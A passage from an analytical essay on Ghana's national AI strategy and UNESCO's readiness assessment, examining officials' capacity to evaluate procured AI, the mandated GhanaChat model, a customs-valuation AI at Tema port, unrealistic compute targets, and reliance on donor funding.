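Gordon had warned that officials often cannot judge the technology companies sell them. UNESCO's definition of capacity seems to address this directly, because it includes the ability to assess AI systems. In 2023 UNESCO also said that the method gauges public servants' technical capacities, according to Media India's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy*.

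The questions cover much less. On procurement, the team asks whether the country has rules for buying AI, a special approval process and a list of certified suppliers. On public servants' skills, it asks whether the government has a programme to improve digital skills and whether new employees must take it. A country could answer yes to all of these questions without employing anyone able to test a supplier's product. The method has no set question about how many officials can do this, or whether a ministry has ever rejected a system after testing it.

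UNESCO encourages teams to add useful information beyond what the questionnaire covers, so a good researcher could investigate these points. UNESCO also designed the ethical impact assessment mainly for officials who buy AI, and the team discusses adopting it at the final workshop. However, the assessment depends on the same expertise.

Ghana's strategy has the same gap. Under it, public servants should carry out an ethical impact assessment when they buy AI, and procurement officers would be trained in responsible data use and compliance. Neither measure would necessarily teach officials to check whether a product works. The ministry also proposes tools for auditing and certifying AI systems, which would help if Ghana had independent specialists to use them.

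Some of the strategy's incentives would make it harder for officials to refuse AI systems. Ministers' and directors' performance contracts would include targets for adopting AI, so an official who rightly rejected a poor system could receive a lower score. The government would also build GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data, and require every agency to use it. The ministry's reason is sensible, since staff who use foreign chatbots may send confidential information abroad. But if agencies must use GhanaChat before anyone knows how well it performs, officials lose the choice Gordon wanted them to have.

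In February 2026 the Ghana Revenue Authority began using Publican AI at Tema port to compare the values importers declare with world prices and flag anomalies. Customs revenue rose within weeks from 2.4 billion to 3.6 billion cedis, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026). The increase is impressive if the system caught importers who had been understating values, but revenue would also rise if it overvalued honest shipments and importers paid the extra charges to get their goods released. To tell the difference, officials would need to check a sample of flagged shipments by hand and compare revenue with the same weeks in earlier years.

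### Weak execution and dependence on others

*Ghana's National AI Strategy Looks Great On Paper*, from the Ghanaian technology site Tech Labari, praises the strategy's design but doubts that the government will carry it out. It points to well-planned public bodies that have performed badly because of poor funding, changes of government or weak coordination. Many of the strategy's steps also depend on earlier ones, so one delay could hold up the rest. The strategy gives further grounds for doubt. Most of its actions have a target year of 2025, but the president launched it in April 2026. The ministry also proposes both an independent Responsible AI Authority and a National AI Office within the ministry, with overlapping duties.

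In July 2026, the ministry responded to doubts about an earlier plan by committing to a ten-year delivery framework with annual milestones, as B&FT, a Ghanaian business newspaper, reported in *Nat'l AI Delivery Framework in the offing* (2026). Published milestones would make missed deadlines easier to spot, but the ministry has so far only promised the framework.

Isaac Wiafe, a professor of information technology at the University of Ghana, is more concerned about dependence on foreign technology. In his July 2026 lecture "Why AI is Irrelevant to Ghana", he argued that AI would have limited value for the country unless it was designed to solve local problems and build national capacity, according to the university's *AI Must Serve Ghana's Development rather than Deepen Digital Dependence*. The ministry largely shares this aim, and its strategy favours Ghanaian producers, local-language data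 and domestic computing power.

Some of the ministry's targets for independence are unrealistic. It wants the computers in Ghana to reach a combined 10²¹ operations per second by 2027. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵, so Ghana would need about a million of them. The ministry also wants the country's energy capacity to grow by at least half an order of magnitude a year, which means more than tripling. At that rate, capacity would be 10,000 times its starting level after eight years. Either nobody with the right expertise checked these figures, or the ministry ignored the advice, and both possibilities support Gordon's point about technical judgement in government.

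Ghana also relies on foreign money. The European Union funded its readiness assessment, and British and German agencies supported the strategy. The ministry itself lists the limited long-term sustainability of donor projects as a threat. Still, Ghana might not have had an assessment without the donors, and a Ghanaian professor presented the findings. A donor paying for a study also has less of a conflict of interest than a technology company paying to train its own customers. But a single grant will not keep paying the specialists Ghana needs. The strategy's most promising answer is to put royalties from mining and oil into AI research. Donors could not withdraw that money, although it would rise and fall with commodity prices.
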